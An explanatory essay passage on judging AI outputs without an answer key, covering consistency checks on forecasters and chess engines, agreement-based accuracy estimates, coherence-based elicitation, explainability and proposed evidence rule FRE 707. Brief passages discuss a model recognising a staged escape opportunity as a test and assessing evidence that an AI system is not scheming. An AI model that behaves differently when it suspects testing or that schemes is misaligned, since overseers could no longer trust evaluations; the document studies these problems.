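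For ordinary judgements, testers can make tests hard to distinguish from real use by drawing the cases from real use. A hospital could include old scans with known diagnoses among the day's new ones, in the same format, leaving few differences that the network could use to tell them apart. This is much harder for rare and dangerous situations, such as an opportunity for an AI system to escape its developers' control. Developers have few real examples to copy and can't safely offer a real opportunity, so they have to invent one. The more information a model has about how developers work, the more likely it is to identify the opportunity as a test, because developers would not leave a real one open by accident.

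## What can be tested when nobody knows the right answer?

A consistency check can expose a mistake even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a forecaster gives a party a 60% chance of winning an election and, when asked separately, a 50% chance of not winning it. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, so we can tell before election day that at least one of them is wrong, though not which.

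Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. A programmer who has written a sine function may not know the correct value of sin(1.234), but knows that sin(x) must equal sin(π − x). If the function gives clearly different results for 1.234 and π − 1.234, it has a bug.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) applied the idea to AI systems on questions whose answers people can't judge. Each check uses a relation P between questions and a relation Q that must hold between the correct answers whenever P holds. If P holds but the system's answers violate Q, at least one of those answers is wrong. People have to be able to verify both relations, but they don't need to know any of the correct answers.

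### Chess, forecasts and bail

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that plays chess far better than any person. It gives each position a value from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Nobody can say what the right value is for a complicated position, but some pairs of positions must have equal values. For example, if there are no pawns on the board and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who is winning.

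Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 positions of this kind and compared Leela's values for the rotated and reflected versions. The values differed by more than 0.05 for 20.2% of the positions and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%. They also swapped White's and Black's pieces in 400,000 positions from real games, which shouldn't matter either, and only 0.4% of those values changed by more than 0.05. Positions without pawns are rare in master-level games, so Leela may have been trained less on them.

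Some of the errors were large. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move. Once Black made that move, the estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. But a program that deliberately looked for inconsistencies found up to nine times as many of the larger ones as random sampling did.

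The researchers also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, on questions about the future. They asked each model for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, for the probability that it would not. The two answers should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 points on 52.6% of the questions for GPT-3.5 and 10.9% for GPT-4. The improvement was much smaller on a check based on Bayes' rule, which GPT-3.5 strongly violated 68.6% of the time and GPT-4 58.8% of the time.

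Bail decisions have no agreed right answers, but a longer criminal record should never help a suspect. Researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then changed the suspects' criminal records and asked again. In 78 cases, it refused bail at first but granted it when the record was worse.

An inconsistency shows that at least one of a judge's answers is wrong, but whether the judge is still useful depends on how large and how frequent its errors are. The chess engine Leela contradicts itself and still beats every human player. Fluri and colleagues say that simple logical failures make a model's forecasts inherently untrustworthy, which therefore seems too strong as a general rule. They are more convincing when they warn that finding no inconsistency doesn't show there are no errors.

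*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) gives a precise example of this asymmetry. Suppose a model gives probabilities for skin diagnoses in two ways, once by choosing among all the diagnoses directly and once by choosing a broad category first. If the totals for the broad categories differ, the probabilities for the individual diagnoses must differ by at least as much overall. But equal totals don't show that the individual probabilities agree. The model might give eczema 30% and psoriasis 10% by the first method and the reverse by the second, and their total would be 40% both times.

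### Betting against a forecaster

A forecaster who says 50% one day and 51% the next is technically inconsistent, but nobody should worry about it. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, therefore measure how much money somebody could make for certain by betting against a set of forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities for two events:

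| Forecast | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| A happens | 60% |
| B happens | 50% |
| Both happen | 20% |
| At least one happens | 70% |

The laws of probability require that

P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B),

but here the left side is 110% and the right side is 90%. Treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A trader sells the forecaster tickets on A and on B for $1.10 and buys tickets on "both" and "at least one" for $0.90. If both events happen, the trader pays out $2 and collects $2. If only one happens, the trader pays out $1 and collects $1, and if neither happens, no ticket pays. The trader keeps 20 cents in every case.

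Any three of these forecasts could be right together, so a tester who left out one of the questions would have missed the contradiction. For the same reason, the test can't show which forecasts are wrong. Changing P(A) to 40% would remove the contradiction, but so would changing P(B) to 30%, P(A and B) to 40%, or P(A or B) to 90%.

In the actual measure, prices move as the trader bets, so the profit is limited. It is

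V = max over p of min over ω of Σ log[pᵢ(ω) / Fᵢ(ω)].

Here ω is one way all the questions could turn out, Fᵢ(ω) is the probability the forecaster gave to question i's result in ω, and pᵢ(ω) is the probability the trader moves the price to. The trader chooses the prices that give the highest worst-case profit. If the forecasts are consistent, V is zero. Forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite give a V of about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. The four forecasts in the table give about 0.023.

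The researchers applied ten kinds of check to forecasters built on 2024 models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compared the results with the forecasters' Brier scores on questions whose answers had since become known. A positive correlation means that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Measure | Correlation with Brier score, questions from forecasting platforms | Correlation with Brier score, questions written from news articles |
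| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional probabilities: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| The "both" and "at least one" check above | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on a general-knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Together, the ten checks predicted accuracy only a little better than a general-knowledge test did. A second measure of inconsistency, based on how far the forecasts are from what a consistent but noisy forecaster would produce, did better, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. Part of the correlation arises because stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, and the researchers tested only a small range of forecasters. The results suggest that consistency can help people choose between forecasters before the answers are known, but they don't show that a particular forecast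 is right if it passes the checks.

### A consistent judge can be wrong

Psychologists developed a similar test for human experts in fields without an answer key. David Weiss and James Shanteau reasoned that an expert should be able to tell different cases apart and should give the same answer when the same case comes back. The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau (CWS) index, which also takes its name from the statistician William Cochran, combines the two:

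CWS = discrimination / inconsistency.

A simple version divides the variance of the judge's average ratings for different cases by the variance of repeated ratings of the same case. The formula includes discrimination between cases because a judge who rates everything 50 out of 100 is perfectly consistent but useless.

Suppose two judges each rate three research proposals twice, some weeks apart. The first judge unknowingly favours long proposals, and the second has a rough sense of which proposals will work.

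| Proposal | Outcome, known years later | Judge who favours length | Judge with a rough sense of merit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | Success | 20, 22 | 70, 90 |
| Medium | Partial success | 50, 52 | 40, 60 |
| Long | Failure | 80, 82 | 10, 30 |

Both judges' average ratings for the three proposals have a variance of 900. The first judge's repeated ratings have a variance of 2, so its index is 900/2 = 450. The second judge's have a variance of 200, so its index is 900/200 = 4.5. The first judge's index is 100 times as high, even though that judge ranks the proposals in exactly the wrong order.

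A low index is more informative than a high one, because a judge who rates the same proposal 20 in May and 80 in June can't be right both times. But a program that always gives the same output for the same input has an inconsistency of zero, so software can avoid a low index too easily. To learn anything from repeated cases, testers have to change details that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of a proposal or the order in which the judge sees the options.

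### Estimating accuracy from agreement

A tester with several judges can also look at how often they agree. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating each judge's error rate without an answer key. It assumes that the judges make their mistakes independently, in which case accurate judges will agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones.

Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions, and each is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no. Let pᵢ be the chance that judge i is right, and let sᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, so that s is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for one who is always right. If aᵢⱼ is how often judges i and j agree, then

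2aᵢⱼ − 1 = sᵢsⱼ, and therefore s₁² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

Suppose the first judge agrees with the second on 74% of questions and with the third on 66%, and the second and third agree on 62%. Then s₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so s₁ is 0.8 and the first judge is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for the second judge and 70% for the third. Judges who were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would have the same agreement rates, so the tester must also assume that the judges do better than guessing.

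Dawid and Skene's full method allows each judge to make some kinds of mistake more often than others. It starts with a rough guess at the answers, such as the majority verdict, and uses that guess to estimate each judge's error rates. It then uses those rates to improve the answers, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

The method can give badly wrong accuracy estimates if the judges' errors aren't independent. Suppose the first two judges are copies of a model that is right 60% of the time, and the third is an independent judge that is right 90% of the time. The copies always agree, and each agrees with the third judge on 58% of questions. The formula then estimates the copies' accuracy at 100% and the third judge's at 58%.

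### Models that make the same mistakes

Using models from different companies should help, but probably less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. In a second set of results, from 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, the models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choices.

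Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and if the answer key is wrong, two good models will both choose the right answer and appear to share an error. Neither explanation makes agreement safer to rely on. A tempting wrong answer misleads several judges even if they have nothing else in common.

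Kim and colleagues also tested one model's answers as the answer key for other models. The judging model overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it counted shared mistakes as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong.

The same problem affects evidence from experiments. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each give some evidence that a new AI system isn't scheming. All ten may rely on one theory of how such systems behave. Suppose someone starts with even odds, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the system isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1 against scheming, or a 0.1% chance of it. Now suppose there is still a 20% chance, after seeing the results, that the shared theory is false and the papers show nothing. The chance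 of scheming is then about 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 0.1%, or roughly 10%. Someone who treated the papers as independent would therefore underestimate the risk a hundredfold, even if none of the papers contained a mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues expect more of these hidden connections when AI agents do the research, because the agents share training data and often the same internal settings. Human reviewers share biases too. Checking the papers in pairs may miss some connections, because a group of papers can be connected even if no two of them are. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, knowing one result doesn't help predict the other result or whether the two match, but any two of these three facts determine the third. The connections would be easier to follow if the research relied on a few key papers. But if an agent chooses those papers, people have to trust its choice, which may be another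 tacit judgement.

### Searching for labels that fit together

Researchers have also used consistency to produce answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to draw out what a model already knows without giving it any correct answers. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for a set of true-or-false labels with a high score on

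U = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I.

The sum is high when the model can predict each label yᵢ for example xᵢ from all the others. I is the number of contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct, and α sets the balance between the sum and I.

The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the existing ones, and fixes any contradictions. The new label stays if the score rises, and may stay even if the score falls, though this becomes less likely as the search goes on. The search can also return to earlier examples and correct their labels. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

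In one example, the model has to label four statements as true or false: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Logic requires only that one statement in each pair be true. The information about which one comes from the model's existing idea of harmlessness, which makes it likely that the statements favouring honesty and correct code are true, and that the label on each helps to predict the label on the other.

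A model trained on these labels was right 77.0% of the time when checking solutions to maths problems, compared with 78.1% for one trained on the correct labels. On common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. The most interesting result for tacit judgement came from guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right about 60% of the time. Without anyone having to explain how to tell, the model was right about 80% of the time, as often as one trained on the correct labels.

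But the method finds whichever concept makes the labels easiest for the model to predict, which may not be the concept people want. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems, where they defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. Similarly, someone who wanted to know which research proposals were promising might get a very coherent set of labels for which ones were fashionable.

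In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical explanation in which finding the most coherent set of answers amounts to finding the set to which the original model assigns the highest probability as a whole. The search therefore only brings out information from the model's training. They prove a worst-case guarantee on accuracy, which is strongest when the model's original probabilities are closest to the truth, but stress that this doesn't prove the method is the best available. The theory gives no reason to expect coherent answers to be right on a subject where the model's training was misleading.

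In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how well such methods work in less convenient conditions. They used several kinds of probe and a method similar to Wen and colleagues' search that needs less compute, so their results may not all apply to the original method.

- **Distracting features.** In one experiment, the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. In another, the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were true, but nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.
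- **Rare cases.** The methods had to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after seeing almost only safe ones. All the methods that learned from those examples did poorly.
- **Questions without an answer.** The researchers mixed maths problems with political opinions, which are neither true nor false. The methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths.

The researchers could see these failures because they had the correct answers. Canavan and colleagues warn that in real use, where nobody has those answers, a method could fail unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

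Models can be more consistent without the correct answers. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes models that predict how people answer opinion surveys. A tester asks a model about two opposite answers separately and checks that it accepts exactly one. Models passed this test more reliably with labels from the coherence search than with the correct labels. The search labels can't have been more accurate than the correct ones, so accuracy doesn't explain the extra consistency.

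### Training a system to pass

If consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate, a developer may want to train for consistency. Early experiments suggest that this improves the test results more than the forecasts. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together, strong violations of the check on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the model became slightly less consistent when the same question was reworded.

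Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that corrects itself. It asks a model several related questions, then replaces the model's answers with the consistent probabilities a trader would use to bet against them. For the four forecasts on events A and B, this would lower the first two by about 6 points and raise the others by 4 or 5. The corrected forecasters became more consistent on the checks used to correct them, but didn't reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. This is unsurprising, because the correction adds no information about the world. Even a forecaster that answers 50% to every question would pass several of the checks perfectly.

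Training therefore removes most of a pass's value as evidence of accuracy, but a contradiction still proves an error, however the developer trained the system. Suppose good forecasters pass 90% of checks and bad ones pass 30%. A pass then triples the odds that a forecaster is good. If training raises both pass rates to 99%, a pass no longer changes the odds.

Testers can preserve some of that value by keeping certain checks out of training, or by having a second AI system look for new ones that the forecaster is likely to fail. A forecaster without an accurate picture of the world should find it harder to pass checks it wasn't trained on. Nobody knows how many checks would be enough. AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* lists as an open question whether consistency on any fixed number of questions ensures consistency overall. It also points out that it is often not obvious in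 advance which questions an answer has to be consistent with, so the model has to discover them. For example, a verdict on a research proposal might conflict with a view about another experiment that no tester thought to ask about.

Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks on questions about events up to 2028. Once the answers are known, researchers can see whether the forecasters that were most consistent in advance were also the most accurate over several years. The result will mean less if developers have trained their systems on the checks in the meantime.

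## Is it reasonable to rely on a judgement that comes without reasons?

Suppose a doctor knows that a network classified 95% of similar scans correctly. The network now labels a patient's scan cancerous, and nobody can say why. Whether the doctor may act on that label depends partly on what counts as good evidence and partly on what she owes the patient, and philosophers disagree about both.

### A good record as a justification

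Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Alvin Goldman gave the theory its best-known form in 1979. It explains why people are justified in believing what they see even if they know nothing about how vision works. A tacit judgement could be justified in the same way.

The philosopher Laurence BonJour objected with the story of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has this power or that such a power is possible. Norman comes to believe that the US president is in New York, and he is right. Many philosophers think his belief is still unjustified. On this view, the doctor needs evidence that the network is reliable, which validation is meant to provide. She is better placed than Norman because she has seen the network's test results.

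Reliabilists also have to say which process they mean. The process that labelled this scan could be described as the network reading images, the network reading images from this hospital's machine, or perhaps the network reading images of a rare tumour, and the error rate may be different for each. Philosophers call this the generality problem. It is also a practical problem, since the COVID-19 networks failed on X-rays from other hospitals.

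Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma applied reliabilism to medical AI in 2021 and called the result computational reliabilism. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, stresses that Durán and Jongsma want more than a good test score. Their signs of reliability include formal checks on the software, the competence of the experts involved and the standards of the research field. A program that predicted criminality from photographs of faces would not count as reliable even if it scored well, because experts know that the shape of a face is not a reliable sign of criminality. This safeguard is sensible, but it brings back some of the reasons that reliabilism was supposed to make unnecessary, and nobody can apply it when a network relies on a feature that no expert has considered.

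In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument from the history of medicine, which has often used treatments without knowing why they work. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of paracetamol, which people have relied on for decades although researchers still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. People trust such drugs because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. London concluded that when doctors know little about causes, insisting on an explainable system can harm patients. If an explainable program finds 85 of every 100 cancers and an opaque one finds 90 with no more false alarms, choosing the explainable program means missing five more cancers in every 100.

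The comparison with drugs supports relying on only some AI systems. Drug trials usually measure what happens to patients, while tests of a network often measure only whether its labels are right. Developers also keep replacing their models, including the software in the MASAI trial, whereas paracetamol remains the same molecule. London's argument is therefore most convincing for a system that has had its own trial and hasn't changed since.

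### Human experts are opaque too

The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen objects that nobody can guarantee an opaque AI used all the relevant features of a case and no others. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that nobody can guarantee this for human scientists either, because irrelevant features can influence them unconsciously. It can still be rational to trust scientists' classifications, even though no scientist can accurately account for everything in their mind that led to a conclusion.

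A common answer is that people can at least be asked for their reasons. The legal scholars Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that we routinely ask officials why they made a decision, take the answer as revealing their reasons, and scrutinise the decision in that light. Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, respond that people's real motives are hidden too, and that people tend to invent explanations for their own behaviour. An official who explains a decision is supposed to give the institution's reasons, such as what the law requires, whatever their private motives. Slosser and Olsen think an AI's lack of motives doesn't matter if it can supply legal reasons of the same quality.

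A stated reason can be useful even if it doesn't accurately describe how the decision was made. But a colleague can learn more by asking an expert what would have changed their mind, then checking whether the next case fits the answer. The expert also has a reputation to lose, and perhaps a licence. A language model can answer follow-up questions, but a person or company has to take responsibility for its output.

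People also make judgements they cannot explain, which is a good reply to anyone who says that unexplained judgements are never acceptable. But being no more opaque than a human stock picker is a weak reason to trust an AI. Each judge, whether a person or an AI, still needs testing.

### Interpretable models and the right to object

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that, for high-stakes decisions, people should stop trying to explain opaque models and instead use interpretable ones, which are simple enough for a person to follow, such as a short list of rules or a points score. She argued that an explanation of an opaque model can only approximate it. If the explanation matched the model perfectly, people could use the explanation instead.

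A popular explanation tool called LIME illustrates the problem. Suppose an opaque model refuses Steve a loan. LIME tries out many slightly altered versions of his application, records how the model responds, and fits a simple formula to those responses:

score ≈ b + w₁ × income + w₂ × debt + …

It then reports the weights, which might suggest that Steve would have got the loan with a higher income. But the formula holds only near Steve's case. A straight line can touch a curve at one point without following the rest of it, so another applicant would get different weights. Babic and colleagues call the result a rationalisation.

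Another tool, SHAP, divides a prediction among the inputs the way friends might divide a taxi fare. Suppose Alice would pay $10 alone, Bob would pay $15 alone, and together they pay $20. Alice adds $10 to the fare if she comes first and $5 if she joins Bob. Her share is the average, $7.50, which leaves Bob with $12.50. SHAP calculates each input's average contribution in a similar way. The shares add up, but Steve can't tell from them whether the bank should have used those inputs at all. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that users should treat such outputs as causal explanations, because people who treat them as reasons could rely on the system too much.

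According to Buijsman, several studies found no clear trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, though many people expect one. Meehl's comparisons are also encouraging, since equations that anyone could read did better than clinicians. If a simple model does as well as an opaque one, it is hard to justify using the opaque one for decisions about people's lives. But for images and free text, an equally good simple model may be very hard to find, or may not exist, so Rudin's advice to use interpretable models doesn't help much with the tacit judgements that are hardest to check.

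Steve may also want to object to the decision. The bank may have used the wrong data, missed something or reasoned badly. He can correct the data if the bank shows it to him, but he can't challenge the reasoning without knowing what it was. If the bank says its model is 95% accurate, he still doesn't know whether his case is among the 5% it gets wrong.

Some philosophers think people are owed an explanation even if it would not change a single outcome. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to speak up for their own interests, which includes planning around the rules and seeking a remedy for mistakes. Seth Lazar argues that institutions need to explain how they use power over people for that power to be legitimate. These arguments are persuasive for loans and prison sentences, but they give little reason to object to an unexplained judgement about which chess move to play or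 which protein to study first.

### When accurate advice doesn't improve decisions

Buijsman challenges London by London's own standard of better outcomes, arguing that explainable systems may produce them for patients and others. A person usually makes the final decision, so an accurate system helps only if that person knows when to follow it.

In one experiment he cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then saw the output of a system that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time with its help and 55.5% without. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases.

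People can also rely on a system too much. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with AI help. Those who had a system with 85% accuracy did worse than those whose system had 75%, apparently because they put in less effort. Consultants who used GPT-4 for business problems that it handled badly gave answers 23% worse than colleagues who worked without it. Among the consultants who used GPT-4, those with brief training in it did worse than those without.

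The evidence that explanations would help is weaker. When researchers showed people which features had influenced a system most, or what change would have altered its output, decisions improved little or not at all. Buijsman replies that these explanations probably failed to explain the system, since participants were no better at predicting what it would do. In a few studies, explanations designed to make the answer easier to check did reduce over-reliance. In a study with reasoning puzzles, people who got only answers from a chatbot relied on it more than people who also got explanations, and they kept relying on it after its accuracy fell.

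These studies, like the trial in which doctors gained little from consulting GPT-4, show that accurate advice may not be enough. The evidence is less clear on whether people need to know how the system reached its answer. An argument they can check might help just as much, even if it had nothing to do with the system's own processing.

Buijsman also thinks explanations help people correct mistakes later. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, anyone could guess the cause from the moon's colour and shape. Subtler errors are harder to diagnose and therefore to fix. But he accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better decisions overall, its outcomes give no reason to reject it.

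His solution is to give opaque systems a different role. He describes three arrangements in which a person can explain the decision without mentioning the AI's reasons:

- **Sepsis.** The system suggests possible diagnoses and tests that would reduce the uncertainty. Clinicians then make the diagnosis from test results they understand.
- **Breast cancer screening.** One radiologist and one AI system read each mammogram independently, and a woman has further tests if either flags a possible cancer.
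- **Health insurance.** The system approves claims that score above a threshold. An employee assesses the rest without AI help, so a person can explain every refusal.

This is a practical way to use a tacit judgement without relying on it completely. It leaves some errors undetected, because clinicians may never run a test that the sepsis system failed to suggest. It also depends on a later check that is better than the AI's opinion. For example, an AI could suggest experiments on whether a new model is scheming, but someone would still have to interpret the results.

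### Good reasons found afterwards

Babic and colleagues think the demand for explanations is often misplaced and people should ask instead whether a decision is justifiable. They distinguish a motivating reason, which moves someone to act, from a normative reason, which counts in favour of the act. In their example, John donates blood because the donation service will test it for a disease he may have. His motive explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk.

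Tools such as LIME are meant to give something like a motivating reason, which explains what led to a decision. Babic and colleagues argue that the people affected need a normative reason instead, which justifies the decision. They compare this with an appeals court, which reviews the reasons in a trial judge's written opinion and doesn't normally try to find out what led the judge to the decision.

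Suppose an algorithm puts a patient, Tom, low in the queue for a kidney. A justification might refer to how badly he needs it, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how much longer he and other patients could expect to live. It should also show that his race played no part. Knowing how the algorithm works is not enough, because nobody should trust an algorithm that openly gave people a worse chance for driving red sports cars, however easy it was to understand. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if they can't explain it. They want people to write the justifications, because machines are not good at weighing competing values.

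The fairness of a queue for kidney transplants, though, depends on the reasons people can give for it, while a tumour diagnosis can be correct even if no one can give reasons for it.

To test the proposal, suppose that a network with an excellent record classifies a scan as showing cancer, and no doctor can find anything in the scan to support this. The record is the only reason to believe the diagnosis, but it is a good reason to order a biopsy, which is the decision the doctor has to make. Justifiability and reliabilism lead to the same conclusion here, as they do for paracetamol.

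Suppose an AI research agent says the next AI system is not scheming. The agent has no track record of judging comparable systems, and nobody can find good reasons for its verdict. The verdict might be correct, but it wouldn't justify releasing the system. People could reasonably act on a similar hunch about which experiment to run first, but only because little would be lost if the hunch were wrong.

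A justification produced after the verdict is also weak evidence if the model can justify wrong verdicts almost as easily as correct ones. Suppose a capable model can write a convincing case for 90% of correct verdicts and 80% of wrong ones. If people start with odds of 3 to 1 that a verdict is correct, a convincing case raises the odds only to about 3.4 to 1 (3 × 0.9/0.8), and failure to produce one lowers them to 1.5 to 1 (3 × 0.1/0.2). To be stronger evidence, a justification has to contain something that people can check and that justifications for wrong verdicts usually lack.

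### Should developers want wise AIs?

The essay *Tentatively against making AIs "wise"* defines wisdom as forming good views intuitively. On that definition, a wiser AI would reach more of its conclusions without steps anyone could examine. This is a reason to prefer AIs that reason explicitly, at least where people have no track record to judge by. People come to trust a wise person over years, as they see how that person's advice turns out, but a new model has no such record.

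One possible reply is that explicit reasoning may be less safe than it looks, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and a long argument can contain a flaw that nobody finds. Another is that some good judgements have no short argument behind them, so an AI that avoided intuition would lose them. Developers can accept both points and still treat an AI's intuitions as suggestions to test. The essay's worry then applies mainly to decisions that people must make before any test is possible.

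*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) defends the use of intuition by people who work with AI, particularly soldiers. It argues that good character and trained judgement let people notice morally important facts that no rulebook covers. In its example, a system flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a human who reviews the footage sees the mistake.

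That works because anyone can see whether the person is holding a weapon. Wood and Rebera also say that if human judgement could be put into rules, developers would probably have built those rules into machines already. This is a weak argument for a lasting human advantage, since neural networks learn patterns that nobody has written down. War often lacks the valid cues and clear feedback that people need to develop skilled intuition.

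### Where courts draw the line

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side that calls an expert to show that the testimony will probably help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. Experience can be enough, so a fire commander could testify from it. But according to an official note from 2000, witnesses who rely mainly on experience must explain how it leads to their conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis, and how they applied it to the facts.

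In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court considered expert opinions that were only weakly linked to the evidence. Robert Joiner, an electrician, blamed his lung cancer on PCBs, chemicals he had been exposed to at work. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice injected with massive doses developed tumours. The trial judge excluded their opinions, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision. It said that judges need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's own assertion, and may decide that the gap between the two is too great. The experts' data and credentials were not enough to support the step from the mice to Joiner's cancer.

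An AI's output can reach a court without any expert to question. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* gives the example of a malpractice case in which one side presents an AI's diagnostic report as evidence that a doctor missed something. Rule 702 covers AI output if an expert relies on it in testimony. But *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that the rule may not apply if a party submits the output directly, or through a technician who merely pressed a button.

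The committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. The May 2026 draft applies Rule 702's four requirements to AI output offered without an expert witness. The party offering the output would ordinarily still need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

Under the accompanying note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party relying on it has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by producing evidence of a low error rate, for example from validation studies. The court should also consider whether those studies resembled the case at hand and whether independent evaluators had access to the system. This is close to reliabilism, with the burden of proof on whoever wants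 to use the opaque system. The committee remains concerned that nobody can cross-examine an AI, so the note recommends that judges consider warning jurors not to assume a machine is reliable.

Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish an earlier version for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. A year later it revised the rule but decided not to send it forward. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

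In October, outside experts who spoke to the committee struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project, Overley reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

Some critics fear that Rule 707 would make it easier to bring AI evidence into court without a human expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, disagreed in a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, writing that "the status quo already allows this."
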